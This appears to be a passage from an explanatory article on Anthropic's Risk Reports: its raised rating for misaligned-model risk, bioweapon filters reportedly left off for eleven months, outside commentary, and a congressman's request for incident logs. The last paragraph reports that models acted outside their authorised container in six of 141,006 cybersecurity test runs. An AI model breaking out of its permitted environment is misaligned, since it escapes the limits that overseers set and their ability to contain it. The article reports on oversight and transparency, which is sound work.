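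Anthropic instead rates risk in words in its Risk Reports, which evaluate catastrophic risks from its systems. It published the first in February 2026 and another on August 14. Axios reports that in August the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers can tell that the risk went up, but not by how much. Still, using a word may be more honest than giving a percentage when nobody has enough data to calculate one.

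The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that the document's most serious disclosure was that the filters had been off for eleven months, although the rating got most of the attention. A one-page report like Pellwick's would need a separate line for those eleven months, because an overall rating would not show them.

Anthropic's August Risk Report runs to 186 pages, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. He had doubted the value of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed mistakes it could have kept private. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI also considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has required regular briefings for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees help choose the company's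 board. The trust can also request an external review of a Risk Report.

Outsiders sometimes want a simple count that they can't find in a long report. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic for the logs of the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July. He also asked how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container, the restricted environment it was meant to stay in. In a letter of September 2, he complained that he had received neither. Anthropic had already published a related figure, six of 141,006 runs, but it came from cybersecurity tests, not everyday use inside the company.
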